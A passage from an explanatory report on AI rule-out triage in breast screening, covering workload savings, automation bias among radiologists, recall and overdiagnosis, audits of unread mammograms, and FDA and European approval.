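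Rule-out triage cuts reading hours by a smaller share than it cuts the number of readings, because normal examinations are the quickest to read. In PRAIM, radiologists using the AI viewer spent a mean of 39 seconds on an examination tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on any other, according to Eisemann and colleagues. The tag may have hurried them, but normal examinations are also quicker to read without AI. In the Singapore study *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, consultants reading unaided took 73 seconds on a mammogram without cancer and 88 seconds on one with cancer.

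Suppose a programme that screens 10,000 women with two readers starts ruling out 70 per cent of examinations. The table below uses PRAIM's reading times and the numbers of consensus cases and recalls from the 2022 Norwegian simulation at a cut-off of 7. Each consensus case takes 12.5 minutes of radiologists' time and each recall an hour, as in the Norwegian time study.

| | Everyone read twice | 70% ruled out | Reduction |
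|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations read | 10,000 | 3,000 | 70% |
| Readings | 20,000 | 6,000 | 70% |
| Hours of reading | 263 | 112 | 58% |
| Hours of consensus (877 and 479 cases) | 183 | 100 | 45% |
| Hours of recall assessment (317 and 209 women) | 317 | 209 | 34% |
| All hours | 763 | 421 | 45% |

Reading 70 per cent fewer examinations saves 58 per cent of the reading time and 45 per cent of total hours. The saving in total hours depends on recalls falling by a third, as they did in the simulation. If recalls rose by 15 per cent instead, as they did in Córdoba, it would be about 25 per cent.

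In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, AI support shortened the average reading of a tomosynthesis examination from 41 to 36 seconds, with the largest reduction, 30 per cent, on the lowest-scoring examinations. A clinic that already reads with AI support would therefore save less time by ruling those examinations out than one that reads without it.

### How much of a radiologist's year is at stake

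Hovda and colleagues measured how much of a radiologist's working year in Norway goes to reading screening mammograms. All 16 breast centres reported their radiologist staffing for 2024, a total of 95 people in 70.7 full-time equivalent posts. The screening database provided the number of examinations, about 247,000, and reading times from 15 of the centres.

Recorded reading times ran from zero seconds to 4 hours and 47 minutes. The researchers dropped readings longer than ten minutes, assuming the radiologist had been interrupted or forgotten to log out. The remaining readings averaged 41 seconds, less than the minute they allowed for each reading. They counted a working year as 180 seven-hour days.

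On these assumptions, reading took 6.5 person-years, consensus 2.9 and recall assessment 6.2. Together they made up 22 per cent of the radiologists' time, and most of the rest went to women with symptoms and other work outside screening. Replacing one of the two readers with software would save about 3.3 person-years. If each reading took 30 seconds and the working year were longer, all the reading would take 2.6 to 3.0 person-years, and replacing one reader would save about half of that.

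Hovda and colleagues did not model rule-out triage, but the percentages in the table above allow a rough estimate of its effect on workload. Ruling out 70 per cent of mammograms would save about 3.7 person-years of reading, 1.3 of consensus and 2.1 of recall assessment, or roughly a tenth of the country's breast radiologist time. But if the recall rate rose to 5.5 per cent, the highest in the study's scenarios, recall assessment would take another 4.6 person-years, more than the time saved on reading.

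Centres vary widely around the national average. Reading took about 8 per cent of radiologists' time at several centres, but 21 per cent at one where two posts covered nearly 16,000 examinations. Triage would help most at centres like that one. Some posts were vacant, so the true shares are probably higher. But Hovda and colleagues warn that local validation and quality control would take time from radiologists, physicists and IT staff, who are often scarce too.

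### A worklist with more cancer in it

Triage raises the proportion of cancers among the mammograms a radiologist reads. In the Córdoba trial, known cancers made up one in 124 of all examinations and one in 47 of those retained. The radiologist also knows that the software did not class any of the retained examinations as negative.

Rule-out triage removes most of the quick, normal examinations that used to come between the difficult ones. Those examinations may have given radiologists some rest and reminded them how much healthy breasts vary. Losing them could tire experienced readers and give trainees less practice, but the published trial results don't cover either effect.

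The evidence on how the frequency of cancer affects reading is better. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary worklist of an American hospital over nine months. Each went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported noticing anything odd. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 in a single laboratory session.

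The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. False alarms rose from 20 to 27 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

The usual explanation is that people looking for something rare want stronger evidence before they report it and stop searching sooner. When it is common, they report more and miss less. Earlier laboratory work, cited by Evans and colleagues, found that the frequency of cancer did not change radiologists' AUC, a measure of how well they tell cancer from non-cancer. A radiologist reading a list with more cancers may therefore miss a smaller share of them but raise more false alarms.

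The experiment also compared a clinic with a laboratory, where no patient's care was at stake, and this difference may have affected the results. A larger problem in applying the results to rule-out triage is that half of the laboratory mammograms had cancer, a far higher share than in any list triage would leave for radiologists. In the clinic, the inserted cases raised the frequency of cancer from about 0.3 to 1 per cent, which Evans and colleagues considered too small a change to affect how radiologists read.

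In the Californian data, a cut-off of 0.05 would raise the frequency of cancer among the mammograms left to read only from 0.76 to 1.1 per cent. Bernstein and colleagues assumed a 30 per cent gain in detection at that cut-off. If Evans and colleagues are right about small changes in frequency, most of that gain would have to come from the software's marks or from readers knowing that the software had kept the examination, rather than from the higher frequency.

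A Swedish experiment, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested the effects of both a higher proportion of cancers and AI support. Three radiologists reread 758 screening mammograms without being told that half came from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. They worked first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with Lunit's scores and marks. Both rounds included the full routine of two readings and a consensus discussion.

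| | Original screening | Reread without AI | Reread with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled (of 379) | 232 (61%) | 307 (81%) | 284 (75%) |
| Healthy women recalled (of 379) | 6 (2%) | 124 (33%) | 53 (14%) |

Without AI, the rereading found 75 more cancers than the original screening and recalled 118 more healthy women. There were so few extra false recalls per extra cancer only because half of the women had cancer. On the Californian retained list at a cut-off of 0.20, where healthy women outnumber those with cancer by 44 to one, the same shift would mean about 70 extra false recalls for each extra cancer. This is below the 162 that Fan and colleagues consider acceptable in the United States, but the extra false recalls would outnumber those that triage had avoided.

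The radiologists who reread the mammograms had not done the original screening and had no earlier mammograms for comparison. The size of the shift is therefore uncertain, but its direction matches what Evans and colleagues found.

### Following the software when it is wrong

In the Swedish experiment, adding AI made the radiologists more reluctant to recall women. The software's cut-off for flagging an examination came from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists' own threshold moved towards it. With AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it.

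After seeing the software's result, the first readers withdrew 66 of their suspicions and the second reader withdrew 102. In about a third of these 168 withdrawals, the woman had cancer. Readers withdrew suspicions more readily for asymmetries and distorted tissue than for calcifications. Asymmetries were also common among the cancers that Vara scored too low in the million Norwegian examinations, so radiologists may defer to software most on the kinds of findings it judges least accurately.

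This deference is the automation bias that Eisemann and colleagues suspected in PRAIM. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists categorize 50 mammograms on the standard reporting scale, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

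| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that these figures don't predict what would happen in a clinic, because the AI system was not real and the researchers chose its error rate. Picking the wrong category is also a less serious mistake than sending a woman with cancer home.

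In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues at Nottingham had ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then again six weeks later with Lunit's commercial software. On the 14 cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that their eyes also settled on fewer points per second.

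Wrong marks on healthy breasts did less harm. Readers dismissed more of the 14 false alarms with AI than without it, and specificity on those cases rose from 21 to 39 per cent. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that correct suggestions did not change where or how long the readers looked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median reading time was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

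The 60 cases were deliberately difficult and the readers had little experience with AI, which limits how far the result applies to screening. But the direction of the harm matters for rule-out triage. Many of the mammograms on which the software finds nothing would go unread, so radiologists would see its misses mainly in examinations it retained for some other reason. For example, it might mark a harmless spot in the left breast and miss a faint cancer in the right. Cases like this may be among the 13 cancers on retained examinations that Córdoba's AI-supported radiologists passed as normal and the standard readers found.

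Radiologists do not always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second reader would correct a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from software as when it came from a colleague. In another experiment, described in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), AI support improved radiologists' accuracy and helped them focus more of their attention on suspicious areas.

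Whether radiologists see the software's result before or after reading the mammogram themselves probably matters as well. PRAIM's safety net showed an alert only after the radiologist had called the examination normal. Eisemann and colleagues report 2,233 such alerts, of which radiologists accepted 1,077. These led to 541 recalls, which found 204 cancers. More than one in three of these recalls found cancer, compared with about one in seven among all recalls in the AI group. The radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, so they did not simply defer to the software, but nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were for cancers.

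### Why recall can go either way

Triage lowers recall by removing the false alarms that radiologists would have raised on low-scoring examinations. On the examinations they still read, the software's marks and the knowledge that the AI did not rule these cases out can raise recall by leading to new false alarms.

The Californian data show how easily the second effect could cancel the first. At a cut-off of 0.05, radiologists had recalled 9.3 per cent of the healthy women on the retained list. If that share rose to 12.7 per cent, the programme would have as many false recalls as before. At a cut-off of 0.20, the share would have to rise from 11.9 to 32.3 per cent. A cautious cut-off therefore protects against missed cancers, but a smaller rise in the recall rate would cancel the reduction in false recalls.

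In the Córdoba trial, leaving examinations unread probably removed some recalls, while readers recalled more women from the examinations that remained. In the 2022 Norwegian simulation, a cut-off of 7 removed 34 per cent of recalls. If the same held in Córdoba, about 990 of the standard strategy's 1,500 recalls came from retained examinations. The AI strategy recalled about 1,720 women from those examinations, some 74 per cent more. The share removed may well differ in a programme without consensus meetings, but recalls from retained examinations must have risen by more than the overall 15 per cent.

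Ciurescu and colleagues pooled six studies and found that recall was 5 per cent lower when mammograms were read with AI than without it (ratio 0.95, confidence interval 0.81 to 1.12). They rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

| Study | Recall ratio, AI against no AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tomosynthesis practice, United States | 0.79 | 0.70–0.89 |
| Danish programme | 0.80 | 0.74–0.85 |
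| PRAIM, Germany | 0.97 | 0.94–1.02 |
| Tomosynthesis sites with and without AI | 1.00 | 0.80–1.30 |
| MASAI, Sweden | 1.08 | 0.99–1.17 |
| Spanish programme, before and after AI | 1.13 | 1.02–1.26 |

The average is nearly useless to a programme because the studies differ far more than chance would explain. Two have intervals entirely below 1 and one has an interval entirely above it. Ciurescu and colleagues attribute the spread to the choice of cut-off and how programmes settle disagreements, rather than to the software. In GEMINI, the same software used on the same women raised recall when used as an extra check and lowered it in simulated triage, which supports their explanation.

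Rule-out triage leads to fewer disagreements than replacing a reader. When software replaced one reader in ScreenTrustCAD, arbitration rose by 38 per cent. A ruled-out examination has no human reader to disagree with the software. In PRAIM's model of leaving normal-tagged examinations unread, consensus meetings fell by 19 per cent.

### More cancers that might never have mattered

In both PRAIM and Córdoba, many of the extra cancers that radiologists found with AI were ductal carcinomas in situ. In PRAIM, detection of these rose by 68 per cent. Detection of invasive cancer rose by 8 per cent, which could be due to chance.

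The worry is overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. A false alarm ends when further tests find nothing, but a woman with an overdiagnosed cancer does have cancer cells, and neither she nor her doctor can tell that she would have been fine without treatment. *Deep learning-based risk stratification of ductal carcinoma in situ* reports that nearly all patients with the condition have part or all of the breast removed, followed by radiotherapy or hormone-blocking drugs.

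The same paper reports that about 25 to 60 per cent of untreated cases became invasive over 9 to 24 years. If that range applied to PRAIM's additional cases, about six per 10,000 women, between two and five of the six would not have become invasive in that time. This is only a rough guide, because the cases AI helps to find may progress more or less often than average.

Autopsies also give reason to expect that closer searching will find harmless disease. *Prevalence of incidental breast cancer and precursor lesions in autopsy studies* combines 13 studies of 2,363 women not known to have had breast disease. Pathologists found cancer or a precursor in 99 of them. The odds of finding carcinoma in situ were 127 times higher in studies that examined at least 20 tissue sections than in those that examined fewer.

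Finding such cancers early can still help. Some would have appeared later as invasive interval cancers or been found at the next screening, and *Artificial intelligence in the radiologic assessment of ductal carcinoma in situ* notes that surgeons find invasive cancer in 20 to 50 per cent of cases that looked non-invasive at biopsy. In PRAIM, the rate of grade 3 (the most abnormal) invasive cancers was 29 per cent lower with AI. This could reflect earlier detection, but the confidence interval extended almost to no reduction and the women were not randomised.

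Nobody yet knows how many of the extra cases are overdiagnosed. Estimates for breast screening in general range from about 10 to more than 50 per cent, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, partly because researchers define and measure overdiagnosis differently. In *Overdiagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ by grade and definition*, Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues (2025) count the excess of cases in a screened population over an unscreened one. This method needs long follow-up, because cancers that screening finds early count as excess until comparable cancers are diagnosed in the unscreened group. *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis* reports that overdiagnosis is more likely in older women, and that short follow-up hides this.

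Leaving mammograms unread does not cause overdiagnosis, and it may prevent a little, since some of them contain carcinoma in situ. The extra cases of overdiagnosis come from AI-supported reading of the rest, but they affect how a programme should balance gains and losses. About 14 of the 30 cancers that Córdoba gained overall were carcinomas in situ. If many of these would never have caused harm, finding them cannot make up for missing an invasive cancer on an unread mammogram.

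## Removing the only human reader

MASAI and the Danish programme removed one human reader from examinations with a low AI score. Both started from double reading, so one radiologist still read each of these examinations. American clinics use a single reader, so under the same rule no radiologist would read low-score examinations.

The table shows what happens to 10,000 women if the software gives 6,000 of them a low score, about the share in recent American data.

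| | Readings | Women whose mammogram nobody reads |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading, no AI | 20,000 | 0 |
| Double reading, one reader fewer for low scores | 14,000 | 0 |
| Double reading, rule-out triage | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Single reading, no AI | 10,000 | 0 |
| Single reading, one reader fewer for low scores | 4,000 | 6,000 |

A single-reading clinic can't take the intermediate step that European programmes have tested most, which is going from two human readers to one. Rule-out triage also saves it less work, because leaving 6,000 mammograms unread saves 6,000 readings there and would save 12,000 in a double-reading programme.

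### What the radiologist adds to a low score

Radiologists sometimes overrule low AI scores and find cancer. Emily Ambinder and her colleagues at Johns Hopkins Medicine studied 24,520 women who had tomosynthesis in 2024 and 2025. A single radiologist read each examination with the help of Transpara, an AI program. Transpara rated 61.3 per cent of the examinations low risk, as Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*. The radiologists still recalled 8.5 per cent of the women rated low risk, or about 1,280, and eight of those recalled had cancer, which was invasive in six.

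A radiologist also compares the images with a woman's earlier ones. The version of Transpara that a team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested could not do this, according to AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging*. Some software can, such as a system from the American company Whiterabbit.ai that uses the previous images and the previous radiologist's assessment when they are available. In *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography* (Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues, 2022), they were available for 71.2 per cent of examinations from a university hospital in St Louis and 4.1 per cent of those from Onsite Women's Health, a chain of screening clinics.

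Radiologists can have information about a woman that her images don't show. The *Reader bias* study used the original decisions of Swedish radiologists, who could see each woman's biopsy history and any symptom she had reported that day. In Sweden, a woman who mentions a lump to the radiographer stays in the screening group, so software that scores only the images could give her a normal result. A woman with blurred images could also get a normal result, unless someone or something else checks image quality.

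The clinic would also lose its main source of feedback. Ambinder and her colleagues know about the eight cancers only because radiologists read the low-risk examinations. If a faulty update had raised the share of detectable cancers that scored low from 5 to 20 per cent, the radiologists would have found about 34 cancers in the low-risk group, and someone would probably have noticed. With no reader, the clinic would have seen only a fall in detected cancers from 163 to 137 over two years, which is hard to distinguish from chance until most of the two years have passed.

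### What the American simulations found

In an early simulation, *A Deep Learning Model to Triage Screening Mammograms* (2019), a team led by Adam Yala of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a model on about 212,000 mammograms, with cancer outcomes from a regional tumour registry, and tested it on 26,540 others. Radiologists would have read 19.3 per cent fewer mammograms, according to Yee's *AI shows promise for reducing mammography workload*. Sensitivity would have fallen from 90.6 to 90.1 per cent and specificity risen from 93.5 to 94.2 per cent. At the usual frequency of cancer, a test set of that size holds fewer than 200 cancers, so the half-point fall in sensitivity probably represents one more missed cancer.

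The team counted any fall of less than five percentage points as non-inferior. Across the 40 million mammograms that Americans have each year, a five-point fall would mean about 13,000 missed cancers.

*A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography* (Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues, 2024) also used a narrower margin of 0.25 detected cancers per 1,000 examinations, which would still allow 10,000 fewer cancers to be detected each year nationally. The researchers set the cut-off of Whiterabbit.ai's system to keep 99 per cent of cancers in one part of their data, then tested it on American and British examinations that the model had not seen. Whiterabbit.ai funded the work and employed most of the researchers, though a radiologist who was neither its employee nor its consultant controlled the data.

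The table also gives results for a looser target of 97 per cent, from the 2022 version of the paper. The researchers adjusted the percentages to match the normal mix of women at screening, because two of the three samples contained far more cancer than usual.

| | St Louis | Onsite Women's Health | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 11,592 | 1,362 | 1,877 |
| **Target of 99%** | | | |
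| Examinations ruled out | 41.6% | 19.5% | 36.8% |
| False recalls avoided | 31.1% | 11.9% | 17.1% |
| Radiologist-detected cancers lost | 0 of 95 | 0 of 322 | 2 of 552 |
| **Target of 97%** | | | |
| Examinations ruled out | 56.4% | 31.6% | 51.7% |
| Radiologist-detected cancers lost | 2 of 95 | 2 of 322 | 6 of 552 |

Losing no cancers in either American sample is a good result, but the St Louis figure is compatible with a true loss of about 3 per cent. The Onsite result is more certain because that sample included more cancers, but there the software ruled out only a fifth of the examinations, and only a tenth of those from the newer of two scanner models. Pedemonte and colleagues attribute the gap between scanners to having too few cancers from the newer one in the training data. The missing earlier mammograms may also have contributed.

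Triage removed far more false recalls where one radiologist worked alone. In St Louis, specificity rose from 88.9 to 92.4 per cent, which meant 35 fewer false recalls per 1,000 women without cancer. In Britain, where two readers and a consensus had already removed most false recalls, specificity rose from 97.1 to 97.6 per cent, which meant five fewer per 1,000.

The UCLA study tested commercial software, Transpara 1.7.1, on ordinary screening examinations from 2010 to 2019. The software rated each examination as low, intermediate or elevated risk. The researchers used a state registry to identify cancers diagnosed within a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025).

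| | Digital mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 26,693 | 4,824 |
| Rated low risk | 58.2% | 68.1% |
| Negative predictive value of a low-risk rating | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Cancers rated intermediate or elevated | 94.0% | 89.2% |
| Cancers that radiologists had found | 88.6% | 83.8% |
| Radiologists' recall rate | 7.2% | 6.9% |
| Recall rate if the software recalled elevated risk only | 14.0% | 12.1% |
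| Recall rate if it also recalled intermediate risk | 41.8% | 31.9% |

Negative predictive value is high in any screening group, so the sensitivities are more useful. They imply that the AI rated about nine of 149 cancers in digital mammography as low risk, and four of 37 in tomosynthesis. Radiologists had found 132 of the 149. In the worst case, those 132 included all nine cancers rated low risk. If those nine mammograms had gone unread, radiologists would have had to find nine of the 17 cancers they had missed to make up for the loss.

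The recall rates in the last two rows apply to software that recalls women by itself. In rule-out triage, 41.8 per cent of mammograms would still go to a radiologist. Recall would rise only if radiologists felt obliged to act on the software's ratings, and the UCLA team warns that automation bias could lead them to do so.

*Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) reports that the cancers the software missed tended to be smaller and had no microscopic spread to the lymph nodes. The researchers conclude that radiologists can probably trust a low-risk result while interpreting a mammogram, in a programme that screens women every year. This conclusion applies to screening in which a radiologist still looks at the images. It also depends on the yearly interval, whereas the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening every other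 year, which doubles the time a missed cancer has to grow.

### Why an American clinic might do it anyway

The Baltimore figures are the best evidence for rule-out triage in single reading, although Ambinder and her colleagues did not test it. The last column of the table gives the estimated results if nobody had read the low-risk examinations and the radiologists had made the same decisions on the rest.

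| | Before AI (2022–2023) | With AI, everyone read (2024–2025) | With AI, low-risk examinations unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings per 1,000 women | 1,000 | 1,000 | 387 |
| Recall rate | 12.3% | 12.8% | 7.6% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 7.0 | 6.6 |

Compared with the years before AI, the clinic would have found about as many cancers with 61 per cent fewer readings and nearly 40 per cent fewer recalls. Triage would have spared 159 healthy women a recall for each cancer it missed. That ratio was 81 in Bernstein and colleagues' Californian data at a cut-off of 0.05, and Fan and colleagues put the break-even ratio for the United States at 162. By that measure alone, the clinic would roughly break even, before counting the reading time saved.

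With only eight lost cancers, though, the ratio could be from about 80 to 360. The radiologists could also use the software's results, so a low rating may have made them less careful, and eight may be an undercount. On the other hand, the clinic used an older version of Transpara, and a newer version lost far fewer detected cancers in Norway.

Radiologists are short of time. Bernstein and colleagues cite a study of more than 35,000 academic radiologists in the United States whose workload rose by 60 per cent between 2008 and 2020, and report that the number of trainees has not kept pace with the number of scans.

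Supporters also point out that the radiologist whom triage would remove can miss cancers. Radiologists had missed five of the 25 cancers in a recent sample of 3,468 American tomosynthesis examinations, according to AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans*. An algorithm described in RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* (2025) could reduce interval cancers after tomosynthesis by up to a third.

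The cancers that radiologists miss are a reason to give them AI software, but a clinic can do that without leaving any mammogram unread. *Large AI Breast Cancer Screening Trial Increases Detection Rate by 20%*, in The ASCO Post, reports that an AI-supported workflow in the American ASSURE study found 21.6 per cent more cancers than usual care. Detection rose much less among the Baltimore radiologists, from 6.7 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000, and that rise could easily be chance.

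A clinic could also reduce false alarms by asking a second radiologist to check the mammogram before recalling a low-risk woman. The Baltimore radiologists recalled 1,280 low-risk women, 5 per cent of everyone screened, so these checks would add about 5 per cent to the reading. In England, such second opinions remove many false alarms. They would do nothing for the shortage of radiologists, so only the workload argument really depends on leaving mammograms unread.

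### Why it might not be safe enough

If nobody reads the AI-negative mammograms, cancer detection can only fall unless radiologists read the remaining mammograms better than before. This is a stronger objection than the more obvious one, that a woman whose mammogram goes unread gets no second chance until her next screening, because a woman whose only radiologist overlooks a cancer waits just as long.

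Radiologists in Córdoba did read better, but two of them read each retained examination. The Baltimore results give little reason to expect the same gain from a single reader. Nine of the 11 cancers lost in Córdoba were in tomosynthesis examinations, the only type used in the Baltimore study.

There is little prospective American evidence. Allegretto notes that the main European studies took place where mammograms are double-read, and Ambinder and her colleagues call for more research on single reading. A clinic could collect much of that evidence without leaving any mammograms unread. It would score every examination, show the radiologist the result only after the report was final, and count the cancers among the examinations that triage would have left unread. This would take almost no extra radiologist time, and the low scores could not influence the reading.

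Pedemonte and colleagues suggested that the software first mark examinations as negative on the worklist and leave the decision to the radiologist, which they thought more realistic than starting with full autonomy. This would save less time than full autonomy, but probably some, because radiologists in PRAIM read examinations tagged "normal" faster than the others.

Liability is the remaining objection. DenseBreast-info, an educational website, explains that a radiologist always makes the final interpretation, for legal and ethical reasons and because patients prefer it. Lawmakers and insurers could decide who pays when an unread mammogram turns out to show a cancer, but an insurer would have trouble setting a price without knowing how often that happens.

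### How many unread mammograms to check

The most direct safeguard is for radiologists to read a random sample of the ruled-out examinations, as some of the Australian women in Popic and colleagues' discussion groups proposed. Radiologists could then find missed cancers without waiting for them to appear as interval cancers, but such cancers are rare.

Suppose the software normally misses 0.53 cancers per 1,000 ruled-out examinations, as in Baltimore (8 in about 15,000). To check whether that rate has doubled, a clinic chooses a sample size and an alarm level, which is a number of missed cancers that the software should seldom reach at its normal rate but usually will if the rate has doubled. Counts of rare events follow the Poisson distribution, so a count that averages m typically varies by about the square root of m in either direction.

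With 17,000 audited examinations, a working system would produce about nine cancers and a system with twice the miss rate about 18. If the alarm level is 15, the working system has a 4 per cent chance of setting off the alarm by accident, and the failing one has an 80 per cent chance of setting it off. In general, the number of examinations needed is about nine divided by the normal miss rate:

| Where the normal miss rate comes from | Cancers lost per 1,000 ruled-out examinations | Audited examinations needed to notice a doubling |
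|---|---|---|
| Córdoba trial | 0.55 | 16,000 |
| Baltimore | 0.53 | 17,000 |
| PRAIM, control group | 0.23 | 39,000 |
| Norway, Vara, 70% ruled out | 0.15 | 60,000 |

A decline in performance is harder to detect in better software. Larger declines are easier to detect, and about 5,700 audited examinations would be enough to detect a tripling of the Baltimore rate.

The Baltimore clinic screened about 12,000 women a year, of whom about 7,500 had a low-risk rating. If its radiologists audited one in ten of those mammograms, they would need 23 years to reach 17,000. Reading all of them would take a little over two years, but triage would save no reading in that time. A single clinic therefore can't use an audit to detect a doubling in a reasonable time.

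If every American clinic used rule-out triage and audited 1 per cent of its unread mammograms, a national audit would collect the 17,000 it needs in about four weeks. But the pooled count could hide a fault in one AI product or one make of scanner. To catch that, the organisers would need 17,000 mammograms for each combination of software and scanner.

To guard against automation bias in the audit, the clinic could mix the sampled examinations into the ordinary worklist without marking them, as Evans and colleagues did with old mammograms.

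It could also sample more heavily just below the cut-off. In the 2022 Norwegian simulation, detected cancers were more than twice as common among examinations that scored 6 or 7 as among those that scored 5 or less. The sample should still include some examinations from the bottom of the scale, because one drawn only from just below the cut-off would miss a fault that gave obvious cancers the lowest scores.

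### Other safeguards

A stricter cut-off means fewer cancers are lost when the software works normally. In Pedemonte and colleagues' three samples, raising the target from 97 to 99 per cent cut the detected cancers lost from ten to two, and the share of examinations ruled out fell by 12 to 15 percentage points. A stricter cut-off protects much less against a fault that shifts the scores, and it makes the remaining misses so rare that an audit has to be larger to find them.

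A second, independent AI product could catch some of the first one's mistakes if a clinic left a mammogram unread only when both gave it a low score. Suppose each product gives a low score to one in 20 of the cancers that radiologists would find. Both would miss only one in 400 of these cancers if their errors were unrelated, but the second product would add nothing if it missed the same cancers as the first.

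In an international competition, how well algorithms worked varied by cancer type, machine and clinic, and the ten best combined performed close to the level of an average screening radiologist in Europe or Australia, according to RSNA. In an American tomosynthesis sample, one of two FDA-approved products was better at ranking the cancers that radiologists had found (an AUC of 0.952 against 0.908), while the other was better when the researchers also included cancers diagnosed later in the year (0.907 against 0.852).

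Using two products saves less reading time than using one. If each ruled out 61 per cent of examinations, and they agreed on healthy women no more often than chance, only 37 per cent would go unread. Two products also share some weaknesses. Neither can detect a cancer that is outside the image, and both would give a low score if a computer fault attached a healthy woman's images to the wrong name.

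Software that reports how reliable its own reading is, like the Dutch model that measured its uncertainty, might serve a similar purpose. Hall (2026) reports in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* that a system of this kind reached a sensitivity of 93 per cent and a negative predictive value of 94.6 per cent. A predictive value that low means the test sample contained far more cancer than ordinary screening does, so the result is weak evidence about rule-out triage.

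A clinic can also require a radiologist to always read certain women's mammograms. The obvious candidates are women who report a symptom, have had a biopsy, have poor-quality images or had their last mammogram left unread. If this rule covered a fifth of women, and they scored low as often as everyone else, it would reduce the Baltimore saving from 61 to 49 per cent.

It is less clear that first-time attenders belong on the list, since neither the software nor the radiologist has earlier images of them. In Kelly and colleagues' British data, Google's software did particularly well at first screenings, with 39.3 per cent fewer recalls and 8.8 per cent higher detection than the first human reader.

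Finally, someone has to find out which women with unread mammograms later developed cancer, and this can't be left to the clinic. Onsite, for example, mainly does screening and often doesn't hear about a cancer that another hospital diagnoses. As a result, its radiologists appeared to have found 97.6 per cent of all cancers, which is implausibly high. Pedemonte and colleagues acknowledge that the missing cancers inflated the measured sensitivity of both the radiologists and the software.

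Linking the list of unread mammograms to a cancer registry, as UCLA did, would find cancers diagnosed at any hospital in the registry's area and would cover every woman on the list instead of a sample. Results would take more than a year and would include cancers that no radiologist could have seen. Separating those from the cancers a radiologist could have seen would take a review like the Swiss one, which mixed the mammograms under review with normal ones.

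## Approval, law and liability for an unread mammogram

American clinics may not leave mammograms unread, because federal rules require every mammography report to name the physician who interpreted the images. In Europe, one company has held a certificate for rule-out triage since September 2026, but each national screening programme decides whether to allow the practice.

### Software that reorders the list and software that shortens it

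The FDA has cleared products it calls triage software, but they do not do rule-out triage. Under the federal regulation that defines the category (reproduced on FindLaw), the software alerts clinicians to urgent images so that they can read those first. It does not remove cases from the reading queue, and the usual standard of care remains the default for all of them. According to the FDA's product listing, the software may not provide any information from its analysis beyond the alert or the priority.

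MammoSightAI is an FDA-cleared product that tags each screening mammogram by how suspicious it looks. A clinic's worklist can use the tags to put the most suspicious mammograms first. According to MammoSightAI's FDA summary, on Innolitics's website, the radiologist remains responsible for reviewing every mammogram.

Some software only orders the worklist that radiologists read from. If it wrongly gives a woman with cancer a low score, a radiologist still reads her mammogram, a little later. The same mistake does far more harm under rule-out triage because no radiologist reads the mammogram, so the evidence that supported clearing worklist software can't support clearing rule-out software.

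Other American authorisations are also for software used on mammograms that a radiologist reads. Transpara's clearance, which Innolitics also reproduces, covers use as an aid while a physician interprets the mammogram, and warns against basing a patient's care on the software alone. Clairity's Allix5 estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer. The FDA authorised it in May 2025 for use after the radiologist has interpreted the mammogram, according to Innolitics (2025).

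Vara (2026), the Berlin company whose software radiologists used in PRAIM, describes its European certificate as the first in the world for breast AI that reports screening examinations as normal without a radiologist. If that is correct, the FDA had authorised no such device by September 2026. The FDA lists the AI devices it has authorised in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

Most radiology AI reaches the American market through a 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A rule-out device for mammography has no obvious predecessor, so it would probably need the De Novo route, which the FDA uses for new kinds of device. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points to a precedent from 2018, when IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that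 the FDA authorised through this route. IDx-DR checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease in primary care, and no clinician interprets the result. It is an imperfect precedent because it brought a specialist's test to clinics that had no specialist, whereas rule-out triage would remove specialists from reading some mammograms.

### A name on every report

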